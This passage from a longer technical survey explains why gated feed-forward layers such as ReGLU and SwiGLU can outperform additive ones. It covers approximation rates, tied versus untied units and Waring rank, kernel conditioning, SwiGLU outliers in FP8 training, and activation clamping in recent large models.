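Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, shows that a ReLU-gated layer can do better. (The title refers to Shazeer's remark about why gated layers work.) With one input, a gated unit with biases can compute

$$\max(0,\,x-t)\,(\alpha x+\beta),$$

which is zero below the threshold $t$ and quadratic above it. An ordinary ReLU unit, $\alpha\max(0,x-t)$, is a straight line above the threshold. A ReLU layer is therefore piecewise linear, and a ReGLU layer is piecewise quadratic.

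Queiruga's construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ cells of length $h = 1/n$ and puts one unit's threshold at the left end of each cell. Each unit switches on at its threshold and has no effect on the cells before it, so the weights can be chosen one cell at a time, from left to right.

In the ReLU layer, the new unit has one free number, its slope. Queiruga chooses it so that the output meets the target $f$ at the right end of the cell. At distance $s$ from the left end, the remaining error is approximately

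$$\tfrac12 f''\,s(s-h),$$

which shrinks in proportion to $h^2$. The gated unit has two free numbers. One makes the output meet the target at the right end, and the other gives it the same second derivative as the target. This removes the quadratic error and leaves approximately

$$\tfrac16 f'''\,s(s^2-h^2),$$

which shrinks in proportion to $h^3$. Doubling the number of units thus divides the error by four in the ReLU layer and by eight in the gated layer.

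With ten units, the construction approximates $x^3$ with a root-mean-square error of 0.0032 using ReLU and 0.00028 using gates. Comparing equal numbers of units favours the gated layer, because each gated unit has five parameters and each ReLU unit has three. With 16 parameters in total, five ReLU units and three gated units have similar errors, 0.013 and 0.010. With 151 parameters, 50 ReLU units have about 12 times the error of 30 gated units.

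Queiruga then tested the rates by training both kinds of layer, with 1 to 50 units, to fit $1/(1+\cos^2 \pi x)$ at 10,000 points between −1 and 1. The thresholds started evenly spaced, as in the construction. Training used Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss, and double-precision arithmetic, so that neither the optimizer nor rounding would limit the accuracy. On a log-log plot of error against number of units, the slope was −2.13 for ReLU and −3.08 for the gated layer, close to the predicted −2 and −3. About 15 gated units were as accurate as 50 ReLU units. Adding a third factor to each unit steepened the slope to −3.55, short of the −4 that might be expected of a cubic unit.

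The advantage was smaller with more inputs:

| Target | Inputs | Slope with ReLU | Slope with ReLU gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1+\cos^2 \pi x)$ | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| $\sin 4x\,\sin 4y$ | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (synthetic) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Friedman 2 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| Friedman 3 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Airfoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

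Queiruga expected the slopes to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs, because a grid with the same spacing needs many more cells in more dimensions. The slopes for the two-input target are close to the predicted −1 and −1.5, but other targets don't fit as well. Friedman 1, for example, has steeper slopes than predicted, probably because it is a sum of terms that each involve only one or two inputs.

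On the house prices, gates did not make the error fall faster as units were added. With either layer, doubling the number of units reduced the error by only about 6 percent. House prices also depend on factors missing from the eight inputs, and adding units cannot remove the error this causes. Queiruga adds that the faster rate requires a smooth target.

The faster rate may also not be specific to gating. ReLU is an unusually weak baseline here because it is piecewise linear. A squared-ReLU unit is also quadratic above its threshold, and standard results on splines give a layer of such units the same $n^{-3}$ rate. Smooth activation functions can also reach this rate. Yarotsky cites a known result that, for one input and a target with $k$ derivatives, an additive layer with a smooth activation function can reach an error of about $n^{-k}$.

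SiLU shows how this is possible without any multiplication of separate signals. Adding its values at $z$ and $-z$ gives

$$\text{SiLU}(z) + \text{SiLU}(-z) = z\tanh(z/2),$$

which is close to $z^2/2$ when $z$ is small. An additive layer can therefore approximate a square by shrinking the input and enlarging the output. With $z = 3$ scaled down by a factor of ten, the result is 8.93 instead of 9. Four SiLU units can approximate $x_1x_2$ in this way as closely as desired over any bounded range.

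### One direction or two

Squared ReLU also provides a quadratic term, but with one set of weights, whereas a gated layer computes its gate and its value with separate weights. *CP-MLPs*, by Md Rifat Arefin and colleagues at the Mila institute in Montreal, studies what a layer gains from the separate weights. It calls a unit *tied* if its gate and value use the same weight vector, and *untied* if each has its own. Squared ReLU is tied, while bilinear layers, ReGLU and SwiGLU are untied. Without a gate nonlinearity, a tied unit computes a multiple of $(u\cdot x)^2$ and an untied unit computes a multiple of $(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$.

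How many units a quadratic form $x^\top Mx$ needs depends on the eigenvalues of its symmetric matrix $M$. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit vectors $e_i$, its eigenvectors, for which

$$x^\top Mx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2,$$

and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The form curves upwards along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones. If $p$ eigenvalues are positive and $q$ are negative, the form needs exactly $p+q$ tied units but only $\max(p,q)$ untied ones.

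In the tied case, $p+q$ units are enough because the sum above consists of $p+q$ weighted squares. Each weighted square has a matrix of rank one, so $m$ of them add up to a matrix of rank at most $m$. Since $M$ has rank $p+q$, fewer units can't produce it.

Untied units can save width by pairing a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ with a negative one, $-\mu$. If $a$ and $b$ are the corresponding sums $e_i\cdot x$ and $e_j\cdot x$, then

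$$\lambda a^2 - \mu b^2 = \big(\sqrt\lambda\,a + \sqrt\mu\,b\big)\big(\sqrt\lambda\,a - \sqrt\mu\,b\big),$$

which is a single product. After as many pairings as possible, each leftover eigenvalue takes one unit, for a total of $\max(p,q)$.

To see that no smaller number works, suppose that $m$ untied units compute the form and $m < p$. Consider only inputs that are combinations of the $p$ eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Setting the first factor of every unit to zero gives $m$ linear equations in $p$ unknowns, which have a nonzero solution because $m < p$. At that input every product is zero, so the output is zero. But the form is positive there, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the negative eigenvalues rules out $m < q$.

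The form $a^2-b^2$ has one eigenvalue of each sign, so it needs two tied units or one untied unit, $(a+b)(a-b)$. The form $a^2+b^2$ has two positive eigenvalues, so it needs two units of either kind. A form with 60 positive and 40 negative eigenvalues needs 100 tied units or 60 untied ones.

Arefin and colleagues confirmed these numbers by fitting forms in eight variables with six different combinations of signs. The error stayed close to the target's variance when the layer had one unit too few, and fell to the limit of the computer's precision when it had the predicted number.

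A layer with fewer units can still have more weights, because in a transformer with token vectors of length $d$, an untied unit has $3d$ weights and a tied unit has $2d$. The form with 60 eigenvalues of one sign and 40 of the other takes $200d$ weights with tied units and $180d$ with untied ones. If all 100 eigenvalues were positive, the tied layer would take $200d$ weights and the untied layer $300d$. Untying reduces the number of weights only if the less common sign makes up more than a third of the nonzero eigenvalues.

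### Waring rank and border rank

Smooth gates also produce terms of higher degree. Near zero,

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \tfrac12z + \tfrac14z^2 - \tfrac1{48}z^4 + \dots,$$

and multiplying by the value raises each degree by one. The degree-$k$ part of an untied unit is therefore a multiple of $(u\cdot x)^{k-1}(v\cdot x)$, and that of a tied unit is a multiple of $(u\cdot x)^k$.

This makes a large difference for the polynomial $x_1^{k-1}x_2$. One untied unit of degree $k$ computes this polynomial exactly when $u\cdot x = x_1$ and $v\cdot x = x_2$. Tied units have to add up $k$th powers of weighted sums, and the smallest number of powers that add up to a polynomial is its *Waring rank*. This equals the rank of the polynomial's symmetric coefficient tensor when the decomposition uses only symmetric terms. For degree two, it equals the ordinary rank of the coefficient matrix, as *Maximum Waring ranks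 of monomials* (2013) notes.

Waring rank is hard to calculate in general, but Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011) found it for monomials, which are single products of powers, in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials*. *Waring decompositions of monomials* (2012) states their rule that the rank is the product of all the exponents except the smallest, each increased by one. For $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, the smallest exponent is 1 and the other is $k-1$, so the rank is $k$. The rule is for complex numbers, but Arefin and colleagues cite a later proof that it also holds for real numbers whenever the smallest exponent is 1. A layer of tied units therefore needs $k$ units to represent this monomial, while an untied layer needs one.

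The untied unit's advantage is greatest when only one factor differs from the rest. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the rule gives a Waring rank of 2 × 2 = 4, while untied units need two:

$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2x_3 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2x_3.$$

These numbers apply to exact representation. As the first section showed, two cubes can come arbitrarily close to $3x_1^2x_2$, although an exact match takes three. The smallest number of powers that can come arbitrarily close to a polynomial is its *border rank*, and for $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ it is two at every degree, because

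$$\frac{(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^k - (x_1-\varepsilon x_2)^k}{2k\varepsilon} \;\to\; x_1^{k-1}x_2$$

as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $k = 3$, making the error 100 times smaller makes the two coefficients ten times larger.

In two variables, this gap between rank and border rank is as wide as possible. Comas and Seiguer prove in *On the rank of a binary form* that a limit of sums of two $k$th powers has rank at most two or at least $k$. No polynomial of degree $k$ in two variables has rank above $k$, according to *On the ranks and border ranks of symmetric tensors* (2009). So $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ has the highest possible rank, although sums of two $k$th powers approximate it arbitrarily well.

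Border rank limits how many weights untying can save. Arefin and colleagues prove that, at any one degree, $2m$ tied units can approximate whatever $m$ untied units compute, provided the tied units' coefficients may grow without limit. In a transformer layer, $2m$ tied units have $4md$ weights and $m$ untied units have $3md$, so untying saves at most a quarter of the weights. If training keeps the coefficients small, the tied layer can't use this approximation, and the advantage of untying may be larger.

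The difference is also much smaller for typical polynomials than for $x_1^{k-1}x_2$. Theory predicts that a random cubic in five variables, which has 35 coefficients, needs eight tied or five untied units. Arefin and colleagues found the same numbers in numerical fits. Across all their random targets, tied layers needed one to two times as many units as untied layers.

### What training finds

Numerical fits to $x_1^2x_2$ show the difference between rank and border rank. The table below gives the smallest squared error Arefin and colleagues found, relative to the size of the target, and the size of the largest term in that solution.

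| Layer | Relative squared error | Largest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 untied unit | $2 \times 10^{-29}$ | 1.0 |
| 1 tied unit | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 2 tied units | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 83 |
| 3 tied units | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.5 |

Two tied units fit the function very closely but rely on two large terms that nearly cancel, while three represent it exactly using only small terms.

Arefin and colleagues also trained layers with actual gate functions on 200 random inputs. For the target $x_1x_2$, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers needed two units to fit it almost perfectly, and squared ReLU needed four. Each number is twice what the theorem gives for layers without a gate nonlinearity, because a gated layer needs two units to cancel the nonlinearity. Both gate functions satisfy $g(z)-g(-z) = z$, so

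$$g(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) - g(-u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = (u\cdot x)(v\cdot x).$$

A tied version of SwiGLU, which computes $z\,\text{SiLU}(z)$, can also represent $x_1x_2$ exactly with four units. In this experiment, however, its error stayed near $10^{-3}$. The same four-unit layer reached an error of about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ in a separate experiment with different optimizer settings. The larger error was therefore due to optimization rather than a limit on what the layer can represent.

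For the cubic $x_1^2x_2$, none of the layers reached a near-perfect fit. ReGLU and squared ReLU can't represent it, since doubling the input multiplies their output by four but the cubic by eight. SwiGLU can produce the cubic term, but it also produces terms of other degrees, and a finite number of units can't cancel them all. Untied SwiGLU was the most accurate. With four units, it had about a tenth of the error of tied SwiGLU with eight units, which has the same number of input weights.

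Optimization can also fail for untied layers. In another test, Arefin and colleagues constructed targets of degree five and six from three untied units, so a perfect solution with three units existed, but none of 60 training runs found one at either degree. For targets made from three tied units, tied layers succeeded in 77 percent of runs at degree five and 8 percent at degree six.

Arefin and colleagues also compared layers with equal numbers of weights. They trained a small untied SwiGLU network with eight units, then trained other networks to imitate it. Untied networks of the same width could have matched it exactly, but their median relative error was 0.10. Tied networks with the same number of weights had 12 units and reached 0.0009. At one and a half times that size, the untied networks instead had about 75 times less error than the tied ones. When the target was an ordinary tanh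 network, tied networks had 22 percent less error on average at equal numbers of weights. So training doesn't reliably find the better solution, even where untied units can represent a target with fewer weights.

### How much this explains in language models

These results fit some of the evidence from language models. The bilinear layer did better than all three additive layers in Shazeer's experiment, as one would expect if second-degree terms are useful. Ge's half-and-half mixtures of SwiGLU and ungated units test this more directly. Replacing plain ReLU with squared ReLU in the ungated half lowered perplexity by 1.9 percent in the smaller model and 1.4 percent in the larger one. The two versions had the same widths and number of weights, so the square itself seems to have helped.

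In Shazeer's other results, GELU and SiLU layers did no better than ReLU layers. This does not fit so well with the explanation that gated layers did better because ReLU can only form flat pieces, since GELU and SiLU layers can approximate products with a few units. Training may rarely find the small inputs and large output weights that this approximation requires, but that explanation is about trainability, not about which functions the layers can represent.

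The rates Queiruga measured are also hard to apply to language models. The layers in Shazeer's experiment had 768 inputs. If the slopes are inversely proportional to the number of inputs, doubling the width would reduce the error by 0.27 percent with gates and 0.18 percent without them. The functions a layer learns may depend on far fewer than 768 directions, which would make the difference larger. Queiruga calls the faster rate a possible factor in the success of gated layers, but warns that it may not dominate in large models.

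Evidence is mixed on whether separate gate and value weights improve language models. The fairest comparison is between ReGLU and squared ReLU, which use the same gate function and differ only in whether the gate and value weights are tied. In Ge's experiments, squared ReLU had 2.5 percent lower perplexity than ReGLU when both models had 75 million weights and 3.2 percent lower when both had 152 million, and it did better with every random seed. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that SwiGLU did better than squared ReLU, but those layers differ in both gate function and tying, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

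The theory of tied and untied units is consistent with either outcome, because whether a function needs fewer tied or untied units depends on the signs of the eigenvalues and on how often a single factor differs from the rest. Arefin and colleagues tested only synthetic targets, not the functions that language models learn. Gated layers might also perform better without needing fewer units, if they train faster, as Lyu and colleagues argue.

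## How multiplication changes training

Consider a network that is just $K$ weights multiplied together, with a target output of 1. If the loss is half the squared error,

$$L = \tfrac12\,(w_1w_2\cdots w_K - 1)^2,$$

then the gradient for each weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. The table shows what happens when every weight starts at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

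| Number of weights $K$ | Gradient for each weight at the start | Steps until the weights reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | −0.099 | 19 |
| 3 | −0.00999 | 83 |
| 10 | −0.000000001 | about 125 million |

The error is close to −1 in every row, but each weight's gradient is scaled by the product of the other weights, so small weights make the gradients small. If there are two or more weights and they all start at exactly zero, every gradient is zero and the weights never change.

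Large weights cause the opposite problem. If ten weights start at 2, their product is 1,024 and the gradient for each is 1,023 × 512 = 523,776. One step at the same learning rate moves every weight to about −52,376. The next product is about $10^{47}$, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

Deep additive networks also multiply long chains of weights, but the chains are longer in multiplicative networks. A path through a bilinear layer multiplies three weights, compared with two in a standard feed-forward layer.

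Three common measures keep the factors close to a safe size:

- *Initialization* sets the starting size. Ten weights that start at 0.9 have a gradient of −0.25 each, which is easy to work with. In a network with random weight matrices, the equivalent is to choose their scale so that signals neither grow nor shrink. Wu and colleagues do this for polynomial networks by multiplying by $\sqrt{2/m}$ after each degree, where $m$ is the width.
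- *Residual connections* change each factor from $w$ to $1+w$. Small weights then give factors near 1 instead of near 0. The Π-net recursion has such factors built in.
- *Normalization* makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights. Doubling the weights then halves their gradient, so large weights slow training down instead of making it explode.

### The neural tangent kernel

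Despite the longer chains, Lyu and colleagues argue that gated layers train faster than additive ones. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. For a network $f$ with one output, it is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights:

$$k(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

If the output for $x'$ is too high by $e$, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on that example changes the output for $x$ by $-\eta\,e\,k(x,x')$.

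For a single weighted sum $w\cdot x$, the kernel is $x\cdot x'$. A bilinear unit $(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ has the kernel

$$k(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\big[(u\cdot x)(u\cdot x') + (v\cdot x)(v\cdot x')\big].$$

Averaged over random weights with variance 1, this is $2(x\cdot x')^2$. Multiplying two sums therefore squares the similarity between the inputs, up to a constant factor.

In an extremely wide network, each weight has to move so little that the kernel stays almost constant during training. This is the *kernel regime*, and it makes training easy to analyse. Put the kernel's values for all pairs of the $n$ training examples into a matrix $H$. With squared error, the vector of errors then follows

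$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta H)\,e_t,$$

so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, because training diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. The smallest eigenvalue then determines how long the last part of the error takes to disappear. Their ratio is the *condition number*,

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

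With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, the slowest part of the error shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$ per step.

If the kernel matrix for two examples has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The condition number is therefore 19, and reducing the slowest-shrinking part of the error to 1 percent takes 86 steps. Multiplying this matrix entry by entry with another that has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere lowers the off-diagonal entries to 0.72 and the condition number to 6.1. The same reduction in error then takes 26 steps.

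### What a gate does to the kernel

Lyu and colleagues show that gating performs this kind of multiplication. They compare a two-layer ReLU network, $W\max(0,Ux)$, with its ReGLU counterpart, $W(\max(0,Ux)\odot Vx)$. All weights start as random Gaussian numbers. On average over the random value weights, the product of a unit's values for two examples is $x_i\cdot x_j/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor appears in every part of the new kernel, so

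$$H_{\text{ReGLU}} \approx H_{\text{ReLU}} \odot \frac{XX^\top}{d},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. $XX^\top$ is their *Gram matrix*, the table of all their dot products.

The approximation ignores a term of relative size $d/m$. In Shazeer's gated layers, which have 768 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, this ratio is 0.375, so the formula is only rough at realistic widths.

Gating multiplies the cosine of the angle between two examples' gradients by the cosine of the angle between their inputs. If both angles are 60 degrees, gating widens the angle between the gradients to about 76 degrees, so a step on one example affects the other less. Gating has little effect when the inputs point in almost the same direction, because the cosine between them is close to 1.

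For $n$ inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries, and $n > d+1$, the main theorem gives condition numbers of order $n/d$ for ReLU and $n/d^2$ for ReGLU. The ReGLU rate can't hold over that whole range, because a condition number is never below 1 and $n/d^2$ is far below 1 when $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$ (589,824 for $d = 768$). In the paper's appendix, the largest eigenvalues are of order $mn$ for ReLU and $mn/d$ for ReGLU, and the smallest are of order $m$ for both, which gives condition numbers of order $n$ and $n/d$. The main text seems to have lost a factor of $d$ from both rates, which leaves the relative advantage of ReGLU unchanged.

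With 10,000 examples, 100 inputs and a very wide layer, the appendix's formulas give condition numbers of about 17,500 for ReLU and 280 for ReGLU. Nearly all of the difference comes from one ReLU eigenvalue that is far larger than the rest. It arises because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the gradients of all examples a common component. Without this eigenvalue, the formulas give about 330 for ReLU. Subtracting each hidden unit's average output would therefore, in theory, lower the condition number almost as much as adding a gate.

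### Loss crossing and the generalization gap

The theory also predicts that the two loss curves cross when both networks use the same learning rate. The ReLU network improves faster at first because its top eigenvalue is larger, but the ReGLU network eventually overtakes it because its smallest eigenvalue is larger, so it reduces the remaining error faster. For 60,000 Gaussian inputs with 784 entries each, matching the size of MNIST, the smallest eigenvalue of a very wide ReGLU network is about 1.9 times that of the ReLU network. With more than about $d^2/2$ examples, however, the formulas give almost the same smallest eigenvalue for both.

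Lyu and colleagues observed the crossing in two-layer networks on Gaussian data and on MNIST. It also occurred with GELU, SiLU and their gated versions, and was less pronounced at higher learning rates.

They then measured larger networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer to image patches, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Replacing the standard feed-forward layers with gated ones lowered the condition number in both. At equal training loss, gated and ungated networks had very similar *generalization gaps* (the loss on new data minus the loss on training data), and a statistical test found no significant difference. Changing the optimizer affected the gap much more. This suggests that gated networks do better on new data mainly because they fit the training data faster, although the test doesn't rule out a small difference in the gap.

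Real language models are not in the kernel regime, since their weights move far enough to learn new features. The comparison by Loshchilov and Ginsburg is more relevant to them, and its results only partly fit the idea that multiplication speeds up optimization. SwiGLU's lead in loss over squared ReLU grew with model size and training length, whereas a fixed percentage speedup should make the lead shrink as the loss curves flatten.

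### Learning high frequencies

Neural networks usually learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as *spectral bias*. In the kernel regime, this happens because rapidly varying patterns have small eigenvalues.

Multiplication can raise these eigenvalues. For two inputs on a circle at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the kernel of a weighted sum is $\cos\theta$, which contains one frequency. Squaring it gives

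$$\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos2\theta,$$

which contains twice that frequency. A product of more factors reaches higher frequencies still.

Wu and colleagues derive the kernel for a polynomial network that multiplies $N$ ReLU layers, each of which reads the original input. It is

$$k(x,x') = 2N\,(x\cdot x')\,\kappa_1\,\kappa_2^{N-1} + 2\kappa_2^N,$$

where $\kappa_2$ is the average product of a random ReLU unit's outputs for the two inputs, and $\kappa_1$ is the average product of its derivatives. The similarity between two inputs thus enters as an $N$th power. If $\kappa_2$ is 10 percent below its maximum, for example, $\kappa_2^{10}$ is 65 percent below. The kernel becomes more sensitive to small differences between inputs, which helps with fine detail.

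On an ordinary sphere, this kernel's eigenvalues at frequency $\ell$ have a lower bound proportional to $1/(N^2\ell)$, compared with $1/\ell^2$ for additive networks. A tenfold increase in frequency would then lengthen training by a factor of at most 10 instead of 100.

The exact rate cannot hold for all frequencies. A sphere has $2\ell+1$ independent patterns of frequency $\ell$, and the sum of all their eigenvalues equals $k(x,x)$, which is finite. With eigenvalues of $1/(N^2\ell)$, every frequency would add at least $2/N^2$, so the sum would be infinite. The rate for additive networks narrowly fails the same test. The bound also gets weaker as $N$ increases, so it doesn't explain why networks of higher degree should learn faster.

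The experiments are better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained networks of degree 3, 6 and 9 on a sum of patterns on a sphere, with frequencies from 1 to 12, and the higher-degree networks reduced the error faster. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* had earlier reported that networks learned high frequencies faster with a single elementwise product.

For products of many factors, the kernel regime is also far from realistic widths. The theorem that connects the formula to a finite network requires a width of at least $2^{4N-2}$ times a logarithmic factor. For $N = 15$, even without the logarithmic factor, this is about $3 \times 10^{17}$ units, far wider than any real network. Wu and colleagues nevertheless consider the requirement reasonable for the degrees used in practice.

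### Extrapolation

Products also change what a network predicts outside the range of its training data. Along any straight line out from the origin, a ReLU network in the kernel regime eventually becomes linear, while a polynomial network of degree $N$ can follow a polynomial of degree up to $N$. When Wu and colleagues fitted both kinds of network to $x^3+x^2-10x+5$, the ReLU network continued in a straight line outside the training range, while the polynomial network stayed close to the curve.

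For degree two, the paper states that the network should recover a quadratic form exactly everywhere if the training inputs include the unit vector along each axis and its negative. This condition is not sufficient when the target contains products of different inputs. The function $x_1x_2$ is zero at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a network trained on those four points can't distinguish it from a constant zero. The target in the paper's experiment was $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which has no such product. The network extrapolated well after training on points in all directions, but failed when both coordinates of every training point were positive.

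Wu and colleagues also trained networks to do arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, using 90 of the 100 possible pairs. On the other ten, a convolutional network's rounded output was correct 61.7 percent of the time, and adding elementwise products raised this to 82.5 percent. In fully connected networks, products raised the score on unseen pairs from 43.6 to 55.4 percent but lowered it on familiar pairs from 98.0 to 92.6 percent. When answers off by one counted as correct, the two fully connected networks scored almost the same on unseen pairs.

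Extrapolating with a polynomial is risky when the learned coefficients are slightly wrong. Suppose a network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 learns $x^2 + 0.01x^3$ instead of $x^2$. Its error is at most 0.01 in that range. At $x = 10$ the error is 10 percent of the true value, and at $x = 100$ it equals the true value.

### SwiGLU outliers

The same rapid growth can occur inside a language model. When the gate's weighted sum is large and positive, a SwiGLU unit outputs approximately that sum times its value, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. A ReLU, GELU or SiLU unit would only double its output.

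Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, found that training can make a unit's largest outputs even larger by aligning its gate weights $u$ with its value weights $v$. If $u$, $v$ and $x$ all have length one, the largest possible product of $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ is 0.5 when $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. Aligning perpendicular weights therefore at most doubles the largest output. But the weights also grew longer as they aligned, and doubling the length of both quadruples the output.

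Fishman and colleagues attribute the alignment to weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. They assume that training has settled and that the logistic function in the gate is nearly flat for every example, which means that the gate is either fully open or fully closed. Setting the gradients to zero then gives

$$v = Au, \qquad u = Av,$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the inputs and the remaining errors. They conclude that $u = v$ or $u = -v$, and extend this to other gated layers.

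This proof overlooks a case. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$A(u+v) = u+v, \qquad A(u-v) = -(u-v),$$

so the weights can differ if $A$ has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. A bilinear unit that has learned $x_1x_2$ is an example. Its gate weights read only $x_1$, its value weights read only $x_2$, and with weight decay they stay perpendicular. Alignment is therefore not inevitable, particularly in units that make use of their separate weights.

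Fishman and colleagues did see this happen, however, when they trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. In a channel that produced extreme values, the correlation between the gate and value weights was low at first and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion training tokens.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Such outliers are most harmful when a model trains with numbers stored in very few bits. FP8 formats use eight bits per number, which saves time and memory compared with the usual 16-bit format, BF16. The more precise FP8 format can't represent values above 448 or distinguish positive values much below 0.002 from zero. Software therefore multiplies each tensor by a scaling factor to fit it into the available range.

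A single outlier can make this scaling fail. If the largest entry is 100,000, the scaling factor has to be about 0.0045, and every entry below about 0.2 becomes zero. Fishman and colleagues used a faster method that chooses the factor from previous steps. Sudden outliers are more dangerous with this method because they can exceed the range.

With standard FP8, the model trained normally for about 200 billion tokens before the loss diverged. Earlier experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too early to show the problem. Keeping only the SwiGLU output in BF16 prevented the divergence, which is good evidence that this output was the cause.

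Their remedy, *Smooth-SwiGLU*, gives each hidden channel its own scaling factor $s_i$. For a channel with gate sum $b_i$ and value $a_i$, it computes

$$\frac{1}{s_i}\,Q\big(s_i\,a_i\,\text{SiLU}(b_i)\big),$$

where $Q$ rounds to FP8. The two scalings cancel apart from rounding, so the layer still computes the same function. The outliers remain, but they no longer use up the range that the other channels need. After training, the factors can be merged into the weights.

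| Number format | Training speed compared with BF16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | +37% | Diverged |
| FP8, with SwiGLU output in BF16 | +27% | Converged |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | +34% | Converged |

After 2 trillion tokens, the model with Smooth-SwiGLU was about as accurate as the BF16 model on four language tests.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) notes that gated layers in general, not only SwiGLU, amplify outliers, as does the common practice of normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that switching an open model to FP8 late in training increased training speed by 26 percent. The developers switched back after 300 billion tokens because the loss had risen substantially, and later achieved more stable FP8 training by changing where the normalization takes place.

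Another approach is to choose the scale of all weights and signals in advance. *μnit Scaling* (2025) uses constant scaling factors and reports stable FP8 training up to 13 billion weights, a size at which a conventional FP8 model failed to converge properly. Training with four-bit numbers remains difficult. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) added Smooth-SwiGLU to four-bit training, but the results still fell further behind BF16 as model size increased.

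### Clamping in recent models

Several large models of 2026 limit the values inside the gated layer. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keep the value between −10 and 10 and the gate at or below 10, so no hidden unit can output more than 100 in magnitude. Beyond a limit the derivative is zero, so an extreme value produces no gradient that would push it further. The developers applied the limits throughout training and found that this removed outliers without reducing performance.

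InfiX-V1's developers added such limits only after they saw clear spikes in the loss. *InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most of the spikes to outliers and insufficient numerical precision. The limits and other measures kept training stable enough that the developers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

Training can limit extreme activations by clipping them directly or by limiting the weights. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose model had extreme activations in some of its experts, favors clipping because the activations are the direct cause of the problem and normal values rarely reach the limit. According to the paper, gated layers are especially prone to this growth when trained with Muon, a recent optimizer.

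There are alternatives to clamping. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test run in which the loss spiked as expert outputs grew rapidly. Combined with another change, clipped SwiGLU and an additional gate after normalization stabilized training but slowed it by about 5 percent. The developers instead chose a penalty on large expert outputs, which prevented the spike without this slowdown. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that produces fewer outliers, and reports competitive performance with fewer loss spikes.

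*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* found that capping large gate values in a trained SwiGLU model increased the loss in every test, whereas limiting the gate from the start of training barely increased it. A model apparently adapts to whatever range its gates have during training.

The effect of a limit also depends on which values it applies to. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), clipping outliers in this stream caused frequent loss spikes and a slightly higher final loss. These outliers seem to have a function. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so one very large entry shrinks all the others, and a network can use this to weaken a signal. In the vector (100, 1, 1, 1), for example, dividing by the root mean square reduces each 1 to 0.02. Limits inside a gated layer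 still allow such outliers, because the output projection can combine many moderate hidden values into one large entry.

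## What can be proved about polynomial networks

Most results in the last section come from experiments or from formulas for extremely wide networks. Polynomial networks allow firmer results at ordinary widths, because a finite list of coefficients describes the whole function. The strongest theorems cover units that raise a weighted sum to a fixed power.

### Squared units and low-rank matrices

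The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer whose units square their sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j(w_j\cdot x)^2 = x^\top Mx, \qquad M = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,w_jw_j^\top.$$

The output is linear in $M$, so a loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the output is also convex in $M$ and has no bad local minima there. This doesn't carry over directly to training the network, because a layer of $k$ units can only produce matrices of rank $k$ or less, and training adjusts the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ instead of $M$ itself.

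Training can get stuck even for one unit with one input. Suppose the unit computes $aw^2x^2$ and the target is $-x^2$. At $x = 1$ the squared error is $(aw^2+1)^2$. If $w = 0$ and $a$ is positive, the error is 1 and no small change to $a$ or $w$ lowers it, because $aw^2$ can't become negative until $a$ does. Starting from $a = w = 1$, gradient descent with small steps converges to $w = 0$ and $a \approx 0.71$.

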